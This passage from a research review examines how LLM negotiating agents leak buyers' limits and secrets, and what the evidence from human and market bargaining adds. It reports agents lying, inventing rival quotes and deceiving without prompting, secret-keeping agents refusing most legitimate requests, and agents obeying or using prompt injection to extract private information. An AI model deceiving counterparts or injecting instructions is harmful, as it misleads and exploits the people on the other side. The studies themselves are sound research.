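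These figures probably overstate what a supplier could learn about a real buyer. The researchers chose the limit that went with each description, so the test measures whether an LLM's estimate of what an audiophile would spend matches theirs. When they described the $300 consumer as an investment analyst, the average estimate was $290, but when they described the same consumer as an audio engineer, it was $480. The seller also had five products priced from $50 to $400, so the reader could infer a lot from which one the buyer was considering. Without dollar amounts, the estimates stayed in the right order, but the audiophile's rose to $1,390.

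A supplier negotiating over a single part has no such price list. But a buyer agent whose prompt describes a stopped assembly line might ask about delivery first, which would leak its urgency in a similar way.

### Agents under orders to keep a secret

A secret that affects what an agent needs from a deal is harder to keep than a headphone buyer's budget, which the agent can easily avoid mentioning. Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MAGPIE* with 200 negotiations, each among three to seven agents. In one, an energy commissioner needs a quick agreement because of a data centre that he must not mention. His agent, running on GPT-5, told another party about urgent pressures and a big new project.

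In one condition, the agents had to work out which facts were sensitive. In the other, their prompts listed what to hide and the penalties for revealing it. GPT-5 then judged whether a reader of the transcript could infer each secret.

| Model | Secrets leaked, no instruction | Secrets leaked, told what to hide | Leaked in full, told what to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
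| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate when told what to hide, but the detailed results show 25.0%.)

The instruction helped only a little, and most leaks were hints rather than full statements. A hint can still cost a buyer money, as the remark about ordering today did in the running example. However, the judge's question named the secret, so the judge may have detected hints that a supplier would miss. The agents in these tasks were also working towards a shared goal, which gave them a reason to be open.

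In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi test agents against hostile counterparts. In one test, a product manager's agent must hide from a friendly vendor that the firm has no fully validated alternative. In another, a vendor whose discount expires at midnight asks whether the firm might build the software itself. The agent must not reveal that the firm could do so or that it would take three months. In the car sale described earlier, the seller's agent fails if it admits that there is a minimum price or suggests that the owner is motivated to sell.

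The 13 models fell into two groups, with one model in between. Nine revealed a withheld fact in 12% of runs on the main tests and 18% on tests written later. Three others, including GPT-5, did so in only 3% of runs on the main tests and 1% on the later ones, but they failed to carry out legitimate requests in 67% and 82% of runs, respectively. A buyer's agent that behaved this way would keep the secret but might never complete the purchase. Both groups' leak rates include runs where the agent had nothing to hide, so the rates among runs with a secret must be higher.

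Li and Shi also wrote seven rules for the agent's prompt. Under these rules, the agent must treat the other party as an adversarial stranger, refuse questions without naming what it is protecting, and never make an offer at its private limit. The share of runs with any failure, including unnecessary refusals, fell from 25% to 12% for Qwen3-32B, but rose from 19% to 22% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 71% for GPT-5. These are single runs of 36 tests, so a change of a few points means little, but the rules clearly don't work for every model. Li and Shi conclude that prompting and training mostly replace leaks with refusals.

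*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) estimates how much a consumer loses when their agent leaks information, which none of the experiments above measured. In the study, 17 open models negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a consumer. They revealed the consumer's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Their opponent was a program with fixed rules. If an agent revealed its limit, the program offered exactly that and didn't move. If the agent revealed a deadline, a lack of alternatives or eagerness, the program conceded at most half of the surplus. A simple rule-following agent got 70% of the gain it could have achieved, but none once Liu added a sentence stating its limit.

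That total loss follows from the program's rules, so we can't infer from it how a real supplier would respond. Liu calls the program deliberately harsher than current LLM opponents, since Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that those opponents often fail to exploit a limit they know. Depending on the supplier, a buyer could lose anything from none to all of its gain through the same leak.

### What the offers give away

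A buyer's agent can reveal its limit through its offers alone. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of an agent buying health insurance with a secret budget of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase is 40% of the first. If the increases kept shrinking at that rate, the remaining ones would add up to $67, so the insurer can guess that the budget is about $3,017.

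Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. The agents in them were not LLMs but followed a formula:

offer in round t = opening + (limit − opening) × (t/T)^α

T is the last round and α sets how quickly the agent concedes. Rani then trained three programs on such negotiations to predict the budget. Their predictions were within 5% of the range, or about $300, in 82% to 83% of cases. Always guessing the middle of the range would be that close about 10% of the time.

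An LLM supplier facing an unfamiliar buyer would probably do much worse than Rani's programs, as most models did in TERMS-Bench, where the agents didn't know the rule behind the offers. A supplier that has bargained with the same purchasing agent hundreds of times could come closer to their performance.

### Adding noise to the offers

Rani's solution is to make the offers partly random. It borrows a definition from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's data. Take two limits θ and θ′ that are no more than Δ apart, and any set S of possible offer sequences. The agent's offers are private if

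P(offers in S, given θ) ≤ e^ε × P(offers in S, given θ′) + δ

Here δ is a small allowance for exceptions, not a discount factor. The smaller ε is, the less the supplier can learn. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no sequence of offers can be more than 1.11 times as likely from one buyer as from the other. Seeing the offers could then raise a supplier's estimate from 30% to only 32%.

In each round, the agent works out its planned offer and adds a random amount drawn from a bell curve. The typical size of that amount is

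σ_t = σ_max × (1 − t/T)^β

so the noise is largest at the start and shrinks as the deal gets closer, at a speed set by β. The software then caps the offer at the buyer's limit.

Suppose one buyer has a limit of $100 and plans to bid $70, $80, $90 and $100, while another has a limit of $80 and plans to bid $65, $70, $75 and $80. With σ_max = $10 and β = 1, the typical noise in the four bids is $7.50, $5, $2.50 and $0. The supplier sees bids of $68, $78 and $89. The $100 buyer is only 1.05 times as likely as the $80 buyer to make the first bid, so the supplier learns almost nothing from it. The ratio for the second bid is 3.3, which makes it about as informative as the remark about ordering today. The third bid is above $80, which rules out the $80 buyer. The noise therefore protects the $100 buyer mainly if that buyer can close the deal early.

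In the simulations, noise with σ_max = 0.25 (as a fraction of the budget range) cut the prediction programs' success rate to between 33% and 40%. A program that adapted to the noise succeeded 34% of the time, only slightly more often than its standard version. But the noise also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97.0% to 90.4%, and made negotiations take about 43% longer.

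The buyer also pays more. The final price rose from 89.0% to 90.8% of the buyer's budget, and reached 95.4% at the highest noise level. Rani calls this ratio Nash surplus and treats the first increase as a small benefit, although it means a higher price for the buyer. One likely reason for the increase is that sellers accept offers that noise has raised and refuse those it has lowered.

The formal guarantee is very weak at these settings. Each round adds Δ/σ_t to ε. Rani sets Δ to 1, uses three rounds, and keeps the noise from falling below 0.05. The first two rounds therefore add at least 4 each and the last adds 20, for a total of at least 28. Since e^28 is more than a trillion, the guarantee allows a sequence of offers to be a trillion times as likely under one budget as under another. The proof also assumes that the software caps offers at a public figure, but the experiments capped them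 at the secret budget. Rani acknowledges both problems and relies on the measured drop in successful predictions, which shows that an observer learned less but doesn't establish that a supplier would charge a lower price.

### Inventing another quote

An agent that has no alternative can invent one. In Shah and colleagues' house negotiations, neither side was assigned an alternative, but o4-mini made one up 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5%, and people bargaining over the same house 3%. These figures combine buyers and sellers. Differences this small may not mean much, because an LLM labelled the strategies and agreed only moderately with human reviewers. Invented alternatives were more common when the prompts left out the description of the house and the nearby sale prices, perhaps because the agents then had fewer real arguments.

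In theory, a seller should ignore a buyer's claims about alternatives when the buyer loses nothing by making them, but LLM sellers sometimes believe them. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a negotiation over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. The game had no other seller, but in its private notes the seller called the buyer's threat about another seller credible, and it made a final offer of 50.

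Lying in general is much more common than inventing an alternative. In *PieArena* (2026), a study that ranks negotiating agents, lie rates were about 11% for Grok 4, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get more of the surplus, by 3.2 percentage points for each one-unit difference in lie rates. If lie rates run from 0 to 1, one unit is the difference between never lying and always lying, so the effect is small. It is also only a correlation.

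More deception doesn't necessarily bring better results. In the single-round bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents deceived in more than 84% of cases without any encouragement. Explicit permission to deceive raised the deception density score of GPT-5's messages from 0.64 to 0.78 but didn't improve win rates.

A buyer can also bluff through its orders, as Liang and Xu's high-demand buyers did when they posed as low-demand ones. None of these studies varies only whether the buyer claims to have a rival quote, so they cannot measure how much that claim lowers the price.

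Training an agent to be a tougher negotiator may also make it more dishonest. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had trained the previous version in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and found that this contributed to dishonesty. It removed the training, and the new model was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals.

### Acting desperate

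Showing weakness sometimes gets a buyer a lower price. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an early test environment, and told one GPT-4 agent to fake desperation and beg when negotiating against an ordinary GPT-4 agent. This raised its payoffs by up to 20%. They also tried a "cunning" agent that insulted its opponent. In a game about dividing $100, it won 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff stayed at about $49 because more negotiations ended with nothing.

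Jeon and colleagues later ran 1,737 negotiations between six models from 2024 or earlier, using the same buying and selling game. The production cost was 40 and the buyer's limit was 60. They prompted the desperate agent to exaggerate its neediness.

| Personality in the prompt | Average price as buyer | Average price as seller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.99 | 47.54 |
| Desperate | 46.74 | 47.50 |
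| Competitive | 46.38 | 55.96 |
| Cunning | 47.04 | 55.08 |
| Altruistic | 52.33 | 43.63 |

In the running example, the desperate buyer would pay about $73 and the ordinary buyer about $82. Competitive buyers did as well as desperate ones without showing weakness. Desperate sellers gained nothing on average, while competitive sellers earned far more.

The effect of sounding desperate probably depends on what it suggests about the buyer. "I can't afford more than $75" suggests a low limit, which should lead a supplier to ask for less if it believes the claim. "I need this today and you're the only one who can help" suggests urgency and no alternative, which should lead a supplier to ask for more if it believes the claim. A buyer who really is in a hurry and has no alternative can therefore gain by falsely claiming a low limit.

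The negotiation that Jeon and colleagues reproduce fits this account, except that the desperate agent was the seller. It said that going below 50 would make it default on its loans. The buyer noted privately that the seller's emotional state suggested this was its true bottom price, and accepted 50. The seller could have gone down to 40, so its pleading worked as a false claim about its limit.

Neither experiment separates the two messages, and Jeon and colleagues' prompt mixes urgency with hardship. The agents were only playing a role, since waiting had no real consequences for them. The models may have been responding to an appeal for sympathy, and a supplier trained for profit might be less generous.

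### What a buyer can do about leaks

A company could leave its deadline or lack of alternatives out of its agent's prompt so that the agent can't reveal them. The headphone experiment gives some indirect support, because agents given only a number revealed much less than agents given a description. Removing the words about money from the description wasn't enough to prevent leaks. Alavi and Nozari propose a service that rewrites the description as a generic request before the shopping agent sees it. They also suggest varying the consumer's apparent identity between sessions, or pooling buyers so that sellers can't tell whose conversation they are reading. They tested none of these ideas, and each would make the agent's choices less personal. An agent that hasn't been told the assembly line has stopped might also hold out for too long.

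A company could similarly give its agent a limit of $80 and require it to ask before going higher, so that the agent could leak only the $80 figure. Liu's agents had to ask permission for some deals, but they knew the true limit, so the experiment doesn't test this arrangement. Some of them also stated the lower figure, the one they could accept without asking, in as many as 20% of negotiations.

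Allowing only numerical offers would stop leaks through words but not through concessions. When Shah and colleagues removed free text from the house negotiations, the median price changed by no more than $500, out of a $10,000 surplus, for any of the four models. Sellers run by two of the models still revealed their limits early. Messages can also help a buyer, as in the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, where buyers facing an informed supplier paid more without them.

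A hard price limit in code stops the agent from paying more than the limit, whether by mistake or because a supplier has hidden an instruction in its message. The models Liu tested followed such hidden instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them. Mistaken deals are rarer in *PieArena*, where most models respected their walk-away point in at least 99% of cases and the lowest rate was 95%. But a hard limit doesn't protect the buyer's share of the surplus. If the supplier has learned that the limit is $100, it can ask for $100, and the software will approve the payment. When Liu tested a guard in code on one model, it didn't substantially increase the share of negotiations that ended correctly and without a breach of duty.

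The most direct evidence that a tactic makes a buyer's limit harder to guess is for randomised offers, but it comes from simulated bargainers that follow a formula. Randomised offers also suit a buyer in a hurry poorly, because they would mean a higher price, longer talks and a greater risk of ending up without the part.

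## Evidence from people and from real markets

People also find it hard to profit from knowing the other side's position. In laboratory experiments, their success depends partly on whether the other side knows they have this information. In most experiments with LLM agents, the other side does not know.

### Who knows the other's prize

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) had pairs of people bargain over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, $20 for one player and $5 for the other. Players who failed to agree got nothing. Everyone knew their own prize, and the researchers varied who also knew the other player's. In half of the conditions, both players knew who had received this information. In the rest, they knew only that the other player might or might not have it.

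An equal split of the tickets is worth $10 to the $20 player and $2.50 to the $5 player. Giving the $5 player 80 of the 100 tickets would make each player's expected winnings $4. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, reports that agreements clustered around an equal split of the tickets when the $5 player didn't know both prizes. When the $5 player did, a second cluster appeared at 80 tickets for that player. Whether the $20 player knew both prizes made no such difference.

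Knowing the prizes therefore seems to have helped the poorer player by providing an argument for a bigger share. An earlier experiment by Roth, Malouf and Murnighan also suggests this. When they stated the prizes in an artificial commodity instead of money, knowing them did not have the same effect, although the players' strategic positions were equivalent. A supplier that knows the buyer's limit could similarly argue for a higher price if the current price is $70, where it gains $10 and the buyer gains $30. At $90 the gains would be reversed, so the argument would favour the buyer.

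Pressing the argument cost some players the deal. The lecture slides in Stanford University's *Nash Bargaining* give the share of negotiations that failed:

| Who knew both prizes | Both players knew who was informed | Players did not know who else was informed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both | 17% | 26% |

The failure rate was highest when only the $5 player knew both prizes, and that player didn't know whether the $20 player knew them too. Roth's explanation is that the $20 player honestly doubted that the other prize was only $5, and the $5 player couldn't tell this doubt from a bargaining ploy.

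In that condition, the informed $5 players got better terms but lost as much through failed negotiations as they gained. If an uninformed player gets 50 tickets in the 92% of negotiations that succeed, they average 46 per negotiation. An informed player who reaches a deal only 67% of the time needs about 69 tickets per deal to match that. When both players knew who was informed, the failure rate rose only from 14% to 19%. By the same calculation, the informed player would have needed only about 53 tickets per deal, and probably came out ahead.

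### Sellers that can only accept or refuse

In theory, a supplier that can only accept or refuse the buyer's offer shouldn't gain from knowing the buyer's limit, but human suppliers do. In *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023) had 374 people trade for 30 rounds with changing partners. The good was worth 70 or 90 units to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30. The buyer made a single offer, and both sides knew who had been told what.

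Sellers earned more when they knew the buyer's value, while buyers never gained from knowing the seller's cost. When sellers didn't know the buyer's value, buyers who valued the good at 90 made the low offers expected from buyers who valued it at 70, and sellers accepted them. For example, if the seller's cost is 10, an offer of 40 splits the surplus equally with a buyer who values the good at 70. A buyer who values it at 90 can make the same offer and keep 50 of the 80 units of surplus. A seller who knows the buyer's value can see that this split is unequal and refuse it.

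Huang and colleagues measured inequality as the buyer's share of the surplus minus the seller's, counting refusals and deals that favoured the seller as zero. In the last ten rounds, inequality averaged 10 percentage points when both sides were informed, about 20 when only one was, and 25 when neither was.

In the experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, LLM sellers in the same position mostly did not benefit. This may be because the human buyers, unlike the LLM buyers, knew the seller was informed and had reason to fear a refusal. A supplier that can't make the final offer may therefore do better by letting the buyer know what it has learned.

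The order of offers also matters when people bargain. *Efficiency of Alternative Bargaining Procedures* reviews experiments in which one side has information that the other lacks. In single-round bargaining, simultaneous offers worked less well than letting either side go first. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also used simultaneous offers in the experiment where informed LLM suppliers lost money, but their agents had up to six rounds.

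### Telling the other side about a deadline

People tend to hide their deadlines, which can hurt them. In *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, Moore (2004) argues that negotiators misjudge the effect of revealing a deadline because they think about the pressure on themselves and overlook the pressure on the other side. This fits the theory of private deadlines, in which a supplier that learns of the buyer's deadline has to hurry too.

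Revealing a deadline may help even a buyer with no good alternatives. The experiment in *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* varied time pressure, whether the other side knew about it, and the quality of each side's alternatives. Negotiators benefited from revealing their deadlines whether their alternatives were strong or weak.

This evidence needs independent replication. Gino and Moore published a paper with a similar message in 2008, and Many Co-Authors' page *Paper #140* documents where that paper's data came from. The page also has space for the paper's authors to explain whether they will retract it or repeat the work. The page's existence doesn't show that anything is wrong with the data.

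The advice also applies only to deadlines that end the talks for both sides. *Tik tok tactics*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, distinguishes deadlines from time costs. A buyer whose stopped assembly line costs it $2,000 a day faces a time cost. The supplier loses nothing while the line is down, so a supplier that learns of the stoppage has a reason to hold its price.

### People against an LLM when urgency is known

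In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) recruited 78 participants in Osaka, mostly students, to divide 100 points either with one another or with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The LLM had exact information about how much the participants would lose by delaying. The opener made the first and third offers, and the other side made the second. The opener's discount factor was 0.6 and the other side's was 0.4.

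We can work out the theoretical opening offer by reasoning backwards from the third round. The opener could keep all 100 points in that round, so in the second round the opener would accept no fewer than 0.6 × 100 = 60. The other side could therefore keep 40 points in the second round, which are worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 in the first. The opener should offer 16 and keep 84.

The table shows the average opening offers, with the prices they imply if a supplier opens in the running example.

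| Opener and opponent | Points offered to the other side | Price in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 16 | $93.60 |
| Person to person | 41.7 | $83.32 |
| Person to GPT-5.4 | 38.2 | $84.72 |
| GPT-5.4 to person | 40 | $84.00 |

GPT-5.4's opening offer was exactly 40 points in 128 of 130 cases. Like the people, it took a little more than half and left most of its advantage unused. An LLM supplier that fails to exploit a buyer's urgency may therefore be acting much as a person would.

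Older experiments support that comparison. Fu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heggedal and McKay in which changing people's discount factors had only small and mixed effects. They also cite work by Weg and colleagues in which better alternatives moved people's demands in the direction theory predicts, though not to the predicted levels.

Offering 40 points is not necessarily a mistake. People accepted 86% of GPT-5.4's opening offers, so the average expected gain from the first round alone was about 52 points. If we ignore possible earnings after a refusal, keeping 84 points would do better only if at least 62% of people accepted. Almost nobody made such a low offer, so we can't tell whether that many would have.

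People might avoid such offers because they care about fairness, but also because they fail to plan ahead. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues tracked which information people looked at during a three-round game with an equilibrium offer of $1.25 and an equal split of $2.50. Subjects offered $2.11 on average, and only a little less to computer opponents, which had no feelings to consider. Their searches showed that they rarely reasoned backwards from the last round. After the researchers trained some subjects to do so, those subjects' offers to untrained opponents fell to about halfway between $2.11 and $1.25.

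As the responder in the main human–AI condition, GPT-5.4 refused 20 of 130 opening offers, and each time its counteroffer would have left it worse off than accepting. These counteroffers gave the person 58 points on average. In the running example, this is like an urgent buyer refusing a price of $88, which would gain it $12, and proposing $83.20 instead. The buyer would gain $16.80 at that price, but the delay would reduce the value of that gain to $6.72.

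In another condition, the AI's earnings could determine a participant's payment. People then accepted 98% of opening offers that gave them less than half, compared with 86% otherwise. Fu and colleagues attribute the higher rate to concern for the human beneficiary. That concern would matter for a supplier's agent that earns money for a firm. But the researchers told participants only that their own payment might depend on the AI's earnings, so some may have accepted out of self-interest.

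### LLMs as suppliers and as buyers

A human buyer may assume that an LLM supplier knows more than it does. In a 2024 study by Shen and Jin, described by Fu and colleagues, people changed their counteroffers less when they bargained with an algorithm because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The negotiations were imagined consumer purchases, so participants weren't spending their own money.

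Chen and Huang (2026) studied a situation closer to the supplier's, in which human retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with LLM suppliers. According to Fu and colleagues, the results mostly resembled those of negotiations between people. But LLM suppliers got higher wholesale prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Free conversation may therefore have protected the retailers, although this comparison doesn't show how.

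A chatbot acting as the buyer can get a better deal from human suppliers by negotiating competitively. Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Brave new procurement deals*, ran two laboratory experiments with business students and one online experiment with professional negotiators. The participants sold to a chatbot based on ChatGPT, which negotiated either competitively or collaboratively. The competitive version got a bigger discount, better payment terms and a quicker deal, but the suppliers trusted the collaborative version more and were keener to deal with it again.

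Herold and colleagues also varied whether the product was a non-critical item or a bottleneck item, which a buyer can usually get from only a few suppliers. Buyers of bottleneck items should be in a weaker position, but item type had no significant effect. The suppliers may still have responded to the buyer's weakness, since a small effect could have gone undetected. The result also depends on how clearly the scenario conveyed that weakness.

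Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a 2025 competition at MIT in which toughness did less well. People from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that bargained with one another more than 180,000 times. Cold or ruthless agents sometimes won good terms, but more of their negotiations failed, and warm agents generally performed better. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, suggests that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if it is treated badly. One of the agents that won the best terms used prompt injection, sending its opponents instructions meant to make them reveal private information.

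### Patience and price on eBay

Buyers willing to wait pay less in real transactions, at least for used goods. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, studied 88 million eBay listings from 2012 and 2013 that invited offers. Of these, 25 million received at least one offer. The list price acts as the seller's opening offer, and each side can then make up to three offers.

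Buyers counted as patient if they chose the slowest shipping when faster, more expensive options were available. For used goods, patient buyers paid 7.2 percentage points less than other buyers, relative to the average fixed price of the same product. The difference was 5.7 points after adjusting for both sides' bargaining experience. On a part that normally sells for $80, these differences come to $5.76 and $4.56.

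The buyer chose the shipping after agreeing on the price, so the seller couldn't use that choice to judge the buyer's impatience. Impatience must have affected the price in some other way, perhaps through higher bids or quicker acceptance. Buyers who pay for fast shipping may also have more money, in which case the price difference reflects their spending limits as well as their urgency. Patience alone explained only about 0.05% of the variation in prices for used goods. The estimate for new goods was not statistically significant, but it was too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size.

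The published version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* adds that better outside options improve a bargainer's results, and that people like to split the difference between the two most recent offers, as the LLM agents often did. In the earlier version, Backus and colleagues calculated that an offer exactly halfway between the last two was 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted than its generosity alone would predict, and more likely to be accepted than a slightly better offer.

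A supplier that knows the buyer's limit could take advantage of the habit of splitting the difference. If the buyer has bid $70 and the supplier wants $90, the supplier must ask for $110 before anyone proposes the midpoint. LLM suppliers that knew the limit tended to open lower, at prices the buyer could afford.

Sellers on eBay also risk losing the sale when they hold out for a high price. The researchers compared negotiations in which the seller had made one counteroffer and the buyer had then raised its bid. Sellers who accepted that bid had come down by an average of $13.37 from list prices of about $120. Those who refused had come down by only $5.64 from list prices of about $200, although their buyers had raised their bids by more. Freyberger and Larsen, in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, estimate that for the median eBay product, 43% of negotiations fail even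 when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. Many of these buyers can presumably find another listing, so a failed negotiation may hurt them less than it hurts the seller.

Buyers with only one possible source are harder to find on eBay, but historical ransom negotiations involved such buyers, since only the captor can sell the captive's freedom. Backus and colleagues cite a study by Ambrus and colleagues of ransoms paid to Mediterranean pirates. The study used accidental differences in how long counteroffers took and found evidence that delay served as a signal. This fits the theory that a bargainer can show strength by waiting.

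A seller's delay can also change what a buyer is willing to pay. In experiments by Desai and Jindal, described in Duke Fuqua's *When Waiting Pays*, buyers were more likely to complete a purchase, and sometimes accepted a higher price, after the seller paused unexpectedly, for example to take an important phone call. A supplier's agent that answers within seconds would not produce this effect, and it would fail to account for the effect if it treated the buyer's limit as fixed.

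### Stronger and weaker agents in Project Deal

In Anthropic's office marketplace, the choice of model affected prices more clearly than instructions to bargain hard. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once with the same 69 employees. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

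On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The averages cover only completed sales, so they may also reflect Opus's ability to find better buyers.

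The employees didn't notice the difference. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus agents at 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06, on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. A firm whose agent makes poor use of information about its buyers might not notice either, unless it compares prices.

Sellers who had asked their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per sale, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less. By contrast, in Takenami and colleagues' experiment, telling LLM sellers to open above their target raised prices sharply. A general request to be tough may do little if it doesn't change the opening price.

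### What deployed agents know about buyers

Companies already use bargaining agents on both sides of a sale. Walmart's agent acts for the buyer. On the selling side, Fu and colleagues mention Nibble, a bot that haggles with customers of the clothing retailer ASOS, and an LLM agent on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. They give no figures for how any of these systems sets prices or what information it has about the other side.

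Procurement agents are also unlikely to meet many desperate buyers. According to Herold and colleagues, companies currently use them for non-critical items, where a delay or a failed negotiation usually does little harm. A buyer whose assembly line has stopped would probably have a person negotiate instead.

None of the market data described here links what a supplier agent knew about a buyer to the price it charged. The eBay records contain offers and prices but not what sellers knew about buyers' alternatives. EASP's *Two new large data sources on real-world negotiations* describes a dataset of more than 250,000 wholesale used-car negotiations. It includes the seller's secret reserve price, which doesn't show what the seller knew about the buyer's position. In Project Deal, people told their agents what they would pay, but Anthropic didn't vary whether the seller's agent could see those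 figures.

Researchers could fill this gap with parallel markets like Anthropic's. They could run the same market twice with the same people and goods, and show each buyer's limit and deadline to the seller's agent in only one version. They would also have to count failed sales, since an informed seller might charge more but lose enough sales to earn less. They could tell half of the buyers' agents what the seller knows, to test whether openness matters as much as it seems to with people.
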